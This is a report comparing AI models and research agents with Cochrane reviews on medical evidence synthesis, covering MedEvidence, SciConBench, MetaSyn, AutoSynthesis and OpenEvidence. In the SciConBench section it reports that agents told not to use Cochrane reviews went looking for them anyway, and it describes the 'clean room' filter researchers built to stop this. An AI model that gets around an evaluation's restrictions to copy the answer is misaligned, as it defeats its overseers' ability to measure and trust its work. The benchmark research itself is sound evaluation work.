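The annotators discarded many findings. They used only reviews with 12 or fewer included references, and they kept a finding only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. Findings most often failed this test because the abstracts left out the outcome or gave no clear statistics for it. The annotators also dropped findings in which the reviewers reported a difference but said they were very uncertain about it. Dropping these made marking easier, but a summary that leaves out the uncertainty could easily get such findings wrong.

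The answer key also leaves out some of the reviewers' uncertainty. "Reduces" and "may reduce" both become "lower", although Cochrane reviewers use "may" to signal low certainty. MedEvidence records the certainty grade separately, but a model gets no credit for stating it.

### From three trials to one answer

One question asks whether fewer newborns die when carers clean the umbilical cord with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic, than when they keep it dry. The model gets three trials:

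| Trial | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.98 |
| Nepal | 0.76 | 0.55 to 1.04 |
| Pakistan | 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.85 |

The interval for Nepal includes 1, so that trial alone could not rule out that chlorhexidine makes no difference. A vote count would give two for and one against. Pooling uses the logarithm of each risk ratio and weights each trial by its precision:

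weight = 1 / (standard error)²

pooled log risk ratio = Σ (weight × log risk ratio) / Σ weight

The Bangladesh trial gets about 55% of the weight and the other two about 23% each. A rough calculation from the table gives a pooled risk ratio of 0.75 (interval 0.64 to 0.87). The Nepal trial strengthens the case for chlorhexidine, even though a vote count would treat it as evidence against.

The reviewers answered "lower", as did 16 of 24 models. DeepSeek V3 also gave that answer, but the program marked it wrong, apparently because the model put the word in bold.

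Other questions depend more on pooling. Three trials compared continuous chest compressions by untrained bystanders with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival to hospital discharge, so one model answered "no difference". But the correct answer was "higher", because the pooled result favoured continuous compressions, with a risk ratio for survival of 1.21 (1.01 to 1.46).

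DeepSeek R1 made a different mistake with two trials of donepezil, a dementia drug, in people with multiple sclerosis. In one, clinicians saw significantly more cognitive improvement with the drug (p = 0.036). In the other, the difference also favoured the drug but was not significant (p = 0.097). The model created false balance by calling these results conflicting and answering "uncertain effect", although both favoured the drug. The reviewers pooled them and found a significant benefit.

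### How the models scored

The table gives the percentage of questions that a selection of models got right. For the last column, the researchers withheld the studies to see how much the models could answer from memory. A dash means no result was reported.

| Model | With the studies | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.4 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 58.0 | 39.6 |
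| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.2 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.8 | – |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 36.8 | 11.6 |

A model that always answered "no difference" would get about a third of all the MedEvidence questions right. That follows from figures in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026), which reused the 203 questions on which the reviewers had reached a conclusion. The answer was "no difference" for 46.3% of those 203, "lower" for 27.6% and "higher" for 26.1%.

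Three clinicians also took a short version of the test, with the same material as the models and about ten minutes per question. They averaged 71.7%, and the best scored 75%, which no model matched. But each clinician answered only 20 questions, so one answer was worth five percentage points, and the nine-point gap between their average and DeepSeek V3's score could be due to chance.

Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and slightly worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data". They did worst on "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly. The study's supplement includes confusion matrices, tables comparing the models' answers with the reviewers', which show that models with overall accuracy above 40% seldom chose "uncertain effect" and consistently confused it with "no difference".

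Sometimes a model said which way an effect went when the reviewers were uncertain. One question was how early HIV treatment affects the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in people with a fungal infection. One trial found no significant difference and another found a higher risk, so the model answered "higher". The reviewers were uncertain because very few patients had the reaction, and because the people diagnosing it knew which treatment each patient had received.

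Mistaking weak evidence for "no difference" can mislead just as badly. GPT-4.1 read five trials on how much fluid to give patients around the time of an operation. In two of the trials, major complications were more common with restricted fluids (15% against 5%, and 8% against 2%), but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 answered "no difference", while the reviewers considered the evidence too weak to tell. A patient who read the model's answer would think the two approaches were equally safe. Only one of 24 models got this question right.

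Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence and with the share of individual studies that agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, and 41.2% of the time when none did. These figures are partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also judged which answer each study supported. Two clinicians who repeated a sample of those judgements agreed with it 74% of the time. Still, the pattern makes sense, because when all the studies agree with the review, a reader can copy the answer from any one of them.

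Even on questions with a single study, where there was nothing to combine, no model reached 60%. In one trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell significantly among patients on the drug but not among those on placebo. The reviewers compared the two groups' improvements directly, which is the proper test, and found no difference. All 24 models got this question wrong, including DeepSeek V3, which concluded that the drug worked.

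### Larger, reasoning and medical models

Within a model family, accuracy rose substantially from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but little beyond that. Models trained to reason at length had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek V3 beat DeepSeek R1, its reasoning counterpart, but Llama 3.3 70B improved after training on R1's output.

Extra training on medical text never helped and usually lowered the score. Some of that loss came from formatting. OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model, scored zero because it never answered in the required form, although Polzak and colleagues read its answers and found some were correct. But models that did give a valid answer were right only 58.1% of the time on average, so formatting doesn't explain everything.

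Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 44.8% to 63.2% when the prompt included three worked examples, slightly above DeepSeek V3's 62.4%. The ranking therefore depends partly on how well a model handles the labels and format. DeepSeek V3 did worse with examples, and its score fell by nearly 20 points when it was prompted to act as a Cochrane author and grade each study.

Accuracy fell as the studies got longer, except in models with more than 100 billion parameters. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, another medical model, scored 24.8 points higher with only abstracts, while DeepSeek R1 scored 4.8 points higher with full texts. Giving a tool the full papers, where many of the harms are reported, therefore helps only if the model can handle their length.

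### Is the answer key right?

MedEvidence treats one review team's conclusion as the correct answer, but qualified people can disagree. The three clinicians agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of MedEvidence's answers are debatable. In a 12-patient trial of the drug doxepin, fatigue fell significantly (p = 0.02). The reviewers thought the trial was too small, so the correct answer is "insufficient data", which every model missed. In another review, the only study had 87 infants and two cases of a serious bowel disease, but the correct answer is "uncertain effect". A model can't easily tell from these examples which label to use when a study is too small.

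The "no difference" label is a bigger problem because it includes "no significant difference", which may mean only that the trials were too small to detect one. Some of the confusion between "uncertain effect" and "no difference" therefore comes from the answer key. But this doesn't justify the answer on fluids, where the reviewers had explicitly called the evidence uncertain.

A one-word answer also can't show whether a model would have mentioned harms. One question was whether adding surgery to chemoradiotherapy for oesophageal cancer raises the risk of dying from the treatment. Surgery raised that risk from 0.8% to 9.3% in one trial and from 3.5% to 12.8% in another, and 21 of 24 models answered correctly. But because the question was about those deaths, the result doesn't show whether the models would have mentioned them if a patient had asked whether surgery keeps the cancer away.

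Models did worse when the studies didn't report harms. One review compared ordinary endoscopy with a version that uses dye to highlight abnormal tissue, and found no studies that reported adverse events. Only 11 of 24 models answered "insufficient data". Llama 4 Scout's reasoning included the fact that most of the papers gave no information on harms, but its answer was "no difference". Cochrane's tables include empty rows to prevent missing evidence from being mistaken for evidence of no difference.

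All 284 questions are about clinical outcomes, so MedEvidence doesn't cover access. It also doesn't test searching, and a tool that has to find its own studies on the open web could do worse.

### Newer models

No 2026 model appears to have a published MedEvidence score, but related tests suggest some of the weaknesses remain. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested models on questions based on systematic review abstracts. GPT-5 beat the much older GPT-4o mini by only 2 to 6 percentage points, and both were weaker at detecting discrepancies and classifying the quality of evidence.

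Mo and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that they answered "uncertain" less often when given trials to read. That is reasonable for questions the reviewers had settled, but it also happened when the researchers replaced the treatment in the trials with a nonsense word or a poison.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, when asked directly, correctly identified a later paper on statins as coming from the same trial as an earlier one. But when weighing the evidence, it counted the later paper as independent support in four out of five attempts. It did reliably classify a challenging result as conflicting or mixed evidence. The Consensus Meter can also count papers from the same trial as independent support.

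*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, is based on 422 meta-analyses from the Nature group of journals, about two-thirds of them clinical. A system must find the relevant studies among 140,585 articles, choose which to include, and write a report. Another model, GPT-5.5, classifies the report's main conclusion as positive, negative or mixed, and the researchers compare that with the published conclusion. They also measure how many of the reviewers' key findings the report covers, such as subgroup patterns and limitations. The table shows results on 86 test questions.

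| System | Reviewers' studies included | Direction correct | Key findings covered | Organisation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.2% | 51.2% | 31.7% | 3.12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51.0% | 51.2% | 32.1% | 2.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 55.8% | 34.7% | 2.65 |
| GPT-5.4 with a separate screening step | 39.3% | 59.3% | 27.8% | 3.95 |
| GPT-Researcher, an agent running on GPT-5.4 | 30.3% | 52.3% | 35.8% | 4.07 |

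With other search methods, the share of correct directions rose no higher than 61.6%. Differences of a few points mean little with 86 questions.

The main problem was selecting studies rather than searching for them. The first three systems in the table received 91.7% of the reviewers' studies among their 200 search results, but included only about half of them. Even when GPT-5.4 received only the reviewers' studies, it included 48%. Some of these omissions may have been reasonable, because the models saw only titles, years and abstracts, and deciding whether a study qualifies can require the full text.

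The systems in the bottom two rows wrote the best-organised reports but used the fewest studies, so a reader who judges a report by how professional it looks could easily trust the wrong one. Even the best system covered only about a third of the key findings, so a report that gets the overall direction right could still omit the subgroup that matters to a particular patient.

### Measuring disagreement between studies

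In several of the wrong answers that Polzak and colleagues examined, the model listed each trial's result but did not try to pool them. Ordinary statistical software can pool the results and measure how much the trials disagree.

The disagreement is called heterogeneity. One of the Cochrane reviews behind MedEvidence pooled two trials of Shanchol, a cholera vaccine, from India and Bangladesh. After two years, the risk ratio for cholera was 0.24 in one trial and 0.55 in the other, so the vaccine prevented about 76% of cases in one and 45% in the other. Reviewers test whether chance could explain such a gap with a statistic called Q:

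Q = Σ weight × (trial's log risk ratio − pooled log risk ratio)²

If all the trials were measuring the same effect, Q would on average equal the number of trials minus one. Here it would be about 1, but it is 19.91. I² turns this into the share of the variation between trials that goes beyond chance:

I² = (Q − (number of trials − 1)) / Q = (19.91 − 1) / 19.91 = 95%

Assuming a single true effect, the pooled risk ratio would be 0.32, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.38. That looks precise, but the interval contains neither trial's result. The reviewers instead used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between settings. It adds the estimated variance between trials, τ² (tau squared), to each trial's own:

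weight = 1 / ((standard error)² + τ²)

With τ² at 0.33, the two trials get almost equal weight. The pooled risk ratio becomes 0.36, and the interval widens to 0.16 to 0.81. The vaccine could therefore prevent from 19% to 84% of cases on average. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

I² can be high even when every trial finds that a treatment works. Both cholera trials found a clear benefit, but they were large enough to show that its size differed, which is why I² was 95%. An AI summary that reported "conflicting evidence" on the vaccine because of that figure would create false balance, while one that reported only "64% effective" would hide a difference that matters to a health ministry.

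### Software that does the pooling

*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both jobs. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, plans the review, chooses the studies, extracts the numbers and, in a separate step, checks each number against the paper. Conventional code then calculates the pooled effect, I² and τ². A full run took about half an hour and cost around $1.50.

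In their detailed test, they asked whether messages written by language models persuade people better than messages from humans or other controls, and compared the result with a meta-analysis by experts. The test was not about a medical treatment.

| | Experts | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled effect, in standard deviations | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
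| I² | 76% | 88% |

Taherinezhad and colleagues describe this as close agreement because the estimates differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance earlier researchers used when reanalysing studies. But the experts found no significant effect and AutoSynthesis found one, so a reader who wanted a yes or no would get opposite answers. The tolerance is also generous for an effect this small. An estimate of −0.15, meaning that AI messages are less persuasive, would also have counted as close agreement.

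AutoSynthesis included five of the experts' seven studies and added three others. One of the three was published after the experts' search. Another should have been left out because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them. AutoSynthesis took 20 effect sizes from the eight studies. A standard random-effects model treats each effect size as independent, which tends to make the confidence interval too narrow when several come from the same study.

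These errors are at least traceable, because the software records each decision and number. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a similar approach for clinical trials that lets reviewers trace every extracted value to a page of the source. Its developers have tested it in only one disease area and used Claude Opus 5 to judge its accuracy.

A pooled number gives the size of an effect and its uncertainty, which a one-word answer leaves out. But it covers only one outcome and can average over groups that differ. In the AutoSynthesis results, AI messages had an overall advantage of 0.143 standard deviations, but the advantage was 0.33 in general persuasion and 0.18 in politics. A health agency that relied on the overall figure might expect AI to write more persuasive vaccination leaflets, but the eight effect sizes from health studies averaged −0.02, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.12.

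## SciConBench: research agents and health search tools compared with Cochrane reviews

Polzak and colleagues gave their models the studies that Cochrane reviewers had already chosen. But when a patient types a question into Google, the tool has to find the studies itself, weigh them and write the answer. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested that whole process in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* Their benchmark, SciConBench, pairs about 9,200 questions with the conclusions of the Cochrane reviews they came from. In the main test, eight AI systems wrote one-paragraph answers to up to 268 of the questions. The best system averaged 0.337 on a scale from 0 to 1.

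The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, is an agent, meaning a model that searches and reads over many steps before it answers. Its average answer contained about 30 separate facts. The Cochrane review's summary supported about 13 of them, contradicted 2, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 15, so the score above doesn't mean that two-thirds of a typical answer was false. The answers covered about a third of the points in the reviewers' conclusions. How bad such an answer is depends on what the unconfirmed facts are and which of the reviewers' points are missing.

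### One question from each review

A language model turned the stated objective of each review into a question. One question is about the benefits and risks of medical treatment before surgery for women with uterine fibroids. Each MedEvidence question covers a single outcome, but this one covers both benefit and harm, so an answer can fail by leaving one out.

Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and judged 92 faithful to the review's objective. They rejected one about stem cell injections for knee arthritis because it also covered how to keep the evidence up to date, which was the reviewers' plan for their own work rather than a medical question.

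All 268 reviews in the main test appeared after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the eight systems, so none of the systems should have seen them in training. However, some new Cochrane reviews update old ones, and Jung and colleagues cite research showing that few updates change the conclusions. A model could therefore have learned much the same answer from the previous edition.

The instructions were to write a paragraph on the strengths and limits of the evidence, including any conflicts between sources. Few people request this when they ask about their own health, so the test summaries should have shown more of these limits and conflicts than summaries in ordinary use do.

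### Why the test blocks the Cochrane review

Cochrane publishes the abstracts of its reviews online, where an agent can find them. The agents were instructed not to use Cochrane reviews, but according to Jung in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, the logs showed agents looking for them anyway. Copying the reviewers' conclusion is much easier than working it out from the studies, so a high score would be little indication of whether an agent could weigh evidence.

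The researchers therefore built a "clean room". The agent's searches and page requests pass through software that removes the target review, and pages that would reveal its conclusion, before the agent sees the results. The tool for finding papers returns only those published before the review. In a check, the software blocked every copy of the target reviews and about 97% of all material it should have blocked. About 7% of what it blocked was harmless. A news story that paraphrases a review without naming it could still get through.

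Agents from the search company Perplexity could not run inside this software, so they got a weaker version with a date limit and a list of up to 20 blocked addresses.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's Google searches triggered the filter 81.8% of the time, and o3-deep-research's 49.6%. Any good search on a medical question is likely to bring up the Cochrane review, so these figures don't measure how often an agent was trying to cheat.

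The main objection to treating the clean room as a guide to everyday use is that a patient is better off if the tool finds the Cochrane review and reports it accurately. The clean-room score is more relevant to questions that have no review or only an outdated one. Jung and colleagues also ran the test on the open web, and those scores are closer to what a user would get.

### From a paragraph to a score

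To score an answer, GPT-5.1 first splits each sentence into atomic facts, each holding a single piece of information, and rewrites them to make sense on their own. A smaller model then removes duplicates and facts irrelevant to the question. The reviewers' conclusion goes through nearly the same process and yields 10 or 11 facts on average.

An LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of another model, then compares each fact in the answer with the review's abstract and plain-language summary. It labels the fact as supported, contradicted or not supported. "Not supported" means only that the judge could not confirm or refute the fact from that text. Precision measures how correct the answer is:

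precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

The judge also checks how many of the reviewers' facts appear in the answer, which gives recall:

recall = reviewers' facts covered / all the reviewers' facts

F1 combines the two, and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains 10 facts, of which 6 are supported, 1 is contradicted and 3 are neither. Its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the reviewers' conclusion has 8 facts and the answer covers 4 of them, recall is 0.50 and F1 is about 0.52. The benchmark averages these scores over all questions.

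Splitting an answer into facts can distort it. One AI answer reported that "some studies" of melatonin in breast cancer had noted less toxicity from chemotherapy. The extracted fact turned this into a general association, and the doctors who checked it marked it as unfaithful. Peters and Chin-Yee found the same overgeneralisation in chatbot summaries, but here the test introduced it. Such errors were rare. Two doctors checked 469 extracted facts and judged 96.4% faithful.

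### How the systems scored

The table shows F1 for a selection of systems. A dash means that the researchers did not test the system without web access.

| System | From memory | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
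| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu, a small open research agent | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

DeepSeek and GLM were later additions, and may have seen some of the reviews in training.

Every system did worse in the clean room than on the open web. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the open-web performance came from finding the reviewers' answer. The first column supports this conclusion. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 without web access, almost the same as the best clean-room score, so searching barely helped when the review was unavailable.

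GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.332 to 0.300 when it could search in the clean room. It covered slightly more of the reviewers' facts, with recall rising from 0.382 to 0.408. But its answers grew by nearly half, and precision fell from 0.366 to 0.294 because much of the extra material wasn't in the review's summary.

DR Tulu did badly partly because of how it searched. About 93% of its tool calls went to the paper search, which returns short snippets, and it almost never opened a full page.

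In September 2026 the researchers tested seven newer models in the clean room, on 185 reviews published since July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 covered more of the reviewers' facts than any other model, with a recall of 0.481, but had the lowest precision, at 0.264. The rise from 0.337 in the main test to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress, because the two tests used different questions.

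Princeton University's *SciConBench* dashboard is meant to make later comparisons more reliable. Each month it tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories on a fixed core set of questions and on panels of newly published reviews, which the models are less likely to have learned in training.

### Contradictions, by answer and by fact

Depending on the system and setting, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the answers in the main test contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. Answer length strongly affects this percentage, because an answer with more facts has more chances to include a wrong one.

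GPT-5.1 on the open web had the highest rate of contradictory answers, at 84.0%, and DR Tulu in the clean room had the lowest, at 44.8%. But GPT-5.1 gave about 54 facts per answer and DR Tulu about 16, and a smaller share of GPT-5.1's facts was contradicted (4.3% compared with 5.3%). A company could therefore lower its rate of contradictory answers by making its product state fewer facts.

Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three products that people already use: Google AI Overview, Google AI Mode and OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians. These tests had no clean room, so the products could use the Cochrane reviews.

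| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answers with a contradiction | Facts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% | 3.0% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% | 6.2% |

The three products look almost equally prone to contradiction when measured per answer, but OpenEvidence's rate per fact was about half of Google's. OpenEvidence wrote much longer answers, with 7,584 facts in total compared with 4,404 for Google AI Overview, so it had more opportunities for error. It covered about half of the reviewers' facts, while the Google products covered about a third.

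Jung and colleagues attribute the products' failures to poor synthesis rather than missing information, because the reviews were online. The audit can't establish this, since the products may not have opened the reviews. Their evidence on agents is more direct because they could read the agents' logs.

### What went wrong in the answers

The researchers read 20 randomly chosen logs and found synthesis errors in 18 of them. Some agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, even after they had retrieved the Cochrane review. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Six logs had errors in finding or choosing studies, such as reading older studies and passing over newer and better ones. In the MetaSyn benchmark, by contrast, choosing which studies to include was the main weakness. Twenty logs are too few to settle which step is the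 bigger problem.

A separate reading of 30 answers found examples of three kinds of error, one of which was overstated certainty. Gemini 3 Pro called the DASH diet, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure, "a powerful intervention" for preventing cardiovascular disease and cited "high-quality evidence". The Cochrane reviewers found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, and rated the evidence low to very low. Gemini's sentence also conflated the diet's effect on risk factors with its effect on the disease. A short trial can show that a diet lowers blood pressure without showing that it prevents heart attacks.

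Some answers lacked detail about outcomes. Sonar Reasoning Pro wrote that programmes for young children with obesity bring "modest but clinically meaningful" reductions in body mass index and "consistently improve" activity, diet and knowledge. The Cochrane review's conclusion also covers quality of life, which the programmes "may slightly improve". According to Jung and colleagues, agents often focus on a few prominent outcomes and leave out others that matter to patients, such as quality of life and everyday functioning.

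The most serious category is getting the direction of an effect wrong, but the published example is debatable. In it, the Cochrane reviewers concluded that surgery to remove the clot after bleeding inside the brain may improve recovery and reduce deaths. The answer from o3-deep-research was that large trials and meta-analyses had found "no statistically significant improvement" with early open surgery. Open surgery is only one way to remove a clot, so both statements could be true. A family that read only the AI's sentence might still refuse an operation that could help. But the error may be reporting one type of surgery, or older trials, as if they were all the evidence, which a developer would fix differently from a model misreading its sources.

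### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5.1's clean-room answers alone contained 14,219 facts. The doctors who worked on the project needed about six minutes per fact, so one doctor would have needed about 1,400 hours for all of them. GPT-5.4 mini, the LLM judge, took about two seconds per fact.

To test whether it could replace doctors, two doctors labelled 129 facts from AI answers against the full Cochrane reviews, and a third settled their disagreements. The two gave the same label 69% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.52, compared with 0.43 for MedEvidence's clinicians on a similar scale. They agreed 83% of the time on whether an answer covered a fact from the Cochrane review.

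The judge agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. This is a good reason to accept the judge as a substitute for one doctor, but a weaker reason to trust the labels themselves, because one doctor may well accept a fact that another calls unsupported.

The judge matched the settled labels on 83% of the facts it checked for correctness and 90% of those it checked for coverage. The 83% is probably slightly too high, because Jung and colleagues tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings and reported the best one's score on the same facts they had used to choose it. Changing only the judge's temperature setting lowered its accuracy to 78% or 79%.

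Some of the judge's errors come from reading too literally. One answer stated that antibiotics don't meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with acute respiratory or sinus infections. Both doctors found support for this in a Cochrane review of antibiotics for colds and runny noses, but the judge rejected the claim because the review used different terms for the illness and the outcome. An agent that paraphrases freely could therefore score lower.

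Errors in the other direction matter more for the share of answers with a contradiction. Suppose a judge wrongly marked just 2% of facts as contradicted. In answers of 30 facts, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.98^30 = 45%

so nearly half of a set of perfectly accurate answers would appear to contradict the review. The 2% is invented, but because real contradictions made up only 3% to 8% of facts, even a small error rate would have a large effect. The doctors' guidelines also counted overstating a finding as contradicting it. "Contradicted the review" therefore covers anything from reversing a result to dropping a "may".

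These problems do not explain the low recall scores. The judge was more accurate on coverage, and the doctors agreed about it more often. Google's products missed about two-thirds of the reviewers' facts, and OpenEvidence missed nearly half. Those gaps are too large to result from the errors of a judge with 90% accuracy.

The scoring also takes few marks off a good answer. When the researchers submitted the reviewers' own conclusions for 100 of the questions, the score was 0.95. That score isn't a human benchmark, because the judge compared the conclusions with abstracts that contained them. A second team of experts reviewing the same studies would use different words, stress different outcomes and score lower. Nobody has measured how much lower, so it is unclear how far 0.411 is from expert performance.

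### What the score can detect in a flat summary

SciConBench is stricter than MedEvidence about certainty. MedEvidence gives "reduces" and "may reduce" the same label, but in SciConBench an answer covers a fact only if it expresses the same certainty. An agent that drops the "may" should therefore lose recall. However, recall doesn't distinguish leaving out a finding from stating it too confidently.

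A bare "yes" also gets a low F1 score. If the reviewers' conclusion has ten facts and an answer correctly states only one of them, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18. But an answer that covers much more of the conclusion can score nearly as low if it also includes a lot of material the review doesn't mention. In the clean room, o4-mini-deep-research and GPT-5.1 had similar F1 scores (0.315 and 0.300), but o4-mini-deep-research had higher precision (0.467 against 0.294) and GPT-5.1 had higher recall (0.408 against 0.298). Recall is the more relevant score for someone worried about missing evidence.

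Recall gives every fact equal weight. Suppose the reviewers' conclusion about the invented heart tablet had eight facts. One answer leaves out only the fact that people with a past stomach ulcer bleed far more often, and another leaves out only a call for more trials in people over 80. Both have a recall of 7/8, or 0.875, although only the first could lead someone to take a tablet that harms them. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which they call decision loss, and leave it to future work.

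Precision also falls only slightly when an answer contains a dangerous mistake. An answer with 30 facts, 20 of them supported and 10 merely unsupported, has a precision of 0.667. If one of those 10 instead reverses the review's main finding, precision falls to 0.644.

A useful answer can also lose precision, because a fact marked as unsupported may be true. The judge sees only the abstract and the plain-language summary, and reviewers often report harms in more detail elsewhere. An agent that reads the full trials and warns of a rare side effect could lose precision for it. An agent could also lose precision for citing newer evidence. For a review of talking therapy for insomnia in people with cancer, reviewers searched for trials in April 2025, and the review appeared at the end of October. If an agent found a good trial from July, the answer key would not include its findings.

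Access claims are at a similar disadvantage. An agent might tell a cancer patient that the therapy also comes as a digital programme and that some insurers won't pay for it. The insomnia review mentions the digital programme, so including it could raise the agent's score. A review of trials would usually leave out insurance coverage, so that claim wouldn't raise the score, and would lower it if it passed the relevance filter.

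## OpenEvidence: AI evidence summaries in clinical use

OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions with a referenced summary of the medical literature. In SciConBench, 50.8% of its answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. Hundreds of thousands of American clinicians now use it every month, so a summary that hides conflicting evidence can affect what a doctor prescribes the same day.

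OpenEvidence uses retrieval-augmented generation on curated sources, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven early evaluations. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that the tool's content partners include the JAMA Network, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and Cochrane. Clinicians sign up with the number that the US government issues to licensed providers. The core product is free to them because drug and medical-device companies fund it through advertising, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). This funding gives researchers a good reason to check whether the answers cover harms as fully as benefits, although advertising doesn't by itself bias an answer.

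### 271 million questions

*Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, which Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026, is the most detailed account of who uses OpenEvidence. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the study covered about 271 million questions from 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians. Clinicians asked an average of about 285 questions each between January 2024 and June 2026, and the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the same period.

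About half of the questions (51.9%) related to clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Physicians asked about treatment (33.1%) more often than diagnosis (13.9%). Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of their questions fell outside their own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, where doctors see every kind of illness. Among surgeons, 70% of questions were on nonsurgical topics, according to Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026).

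Both patterns make an unqualified answer riskier. A poor choice between two treatments may go unnoticed because nobody can see that the patient would have done somewhat better on the other drug, whereas a wrong diagnosis often comes to light when a test comes back or the patient fails to improve. A cardiologist who reads a one-sided summary of a heart drug may remember the trial it left out, but a surgeon probably won't. In *OpenEvidence*, a French-language commentary on the study, Jeannot (2026) adds that most published evaluations cover diagnosis and exam questions. They therefore provide little information about the treatment questions that physicians ask most.

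Doctors within ten years of graduation use OpenEvidence the most relative to their numbers, followed by residents and fellows. These groups have had the least time to learn which medical questions are contested.

There is still a case for quick answers. Common Sense Family Doctor cites a study from around 2000 in which 103 family physicians raised 1,101 questions during patient care. They looked for answers to only 36% of these questions, and spent less than two minutes on average when they did. In a 2022 study of generalist physicians, online resources could answer 93% of the questions, but 32% took more than five minutes. For many questions, the realistic alternative to an AI summary is guessing, and a summary that omits a subgroup may still be better than guessing.

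Patel and colleagues measured use of OpenEvidence, not whether its answers were right or helped patients. Three of the study's authors work for the company, and Jeannot points out that the JAMA Network licenses content to it. An editorial published with the study warns that "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit". In a July 2026 press release, OpenEvidence argued that "Physicians do not return to tools that fail them." About 90% of users return from one month to the next. But doctors can only abandon a tool over failures they notice, and omissions are hard to notice.

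### A heart drug and a miscarriage

Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested OpenEvidence by asking it specific questions about drug treatment and checking both the answers and the sources. They found mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose, according to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). When they asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply to the question.

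A pharmacist who knows the drug could spot the wrong dose, and a doctor could check it against the official label in a minute. The miscarriage error is harder to catch because the research was real, and a reader would have to open the paper to discover that it answered a different question. A summary that doesn't mention the mismatch presents indirect evidence as direct.

WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from a Wisconsin health librarians' association, highlights these errors in summarising sources as largely overlooked by earlier research. A few chosen queries can show that such errors happen, but not how often doctors would encounter them. Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools alongside other resources.

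### 4,979 references

Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references, a problem OpenEvidence seems to have solved. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 references in the answers. They found no confirmed fabrications, although three abstracts had attribution errors. Most of the references were recent and came from prominent journals.

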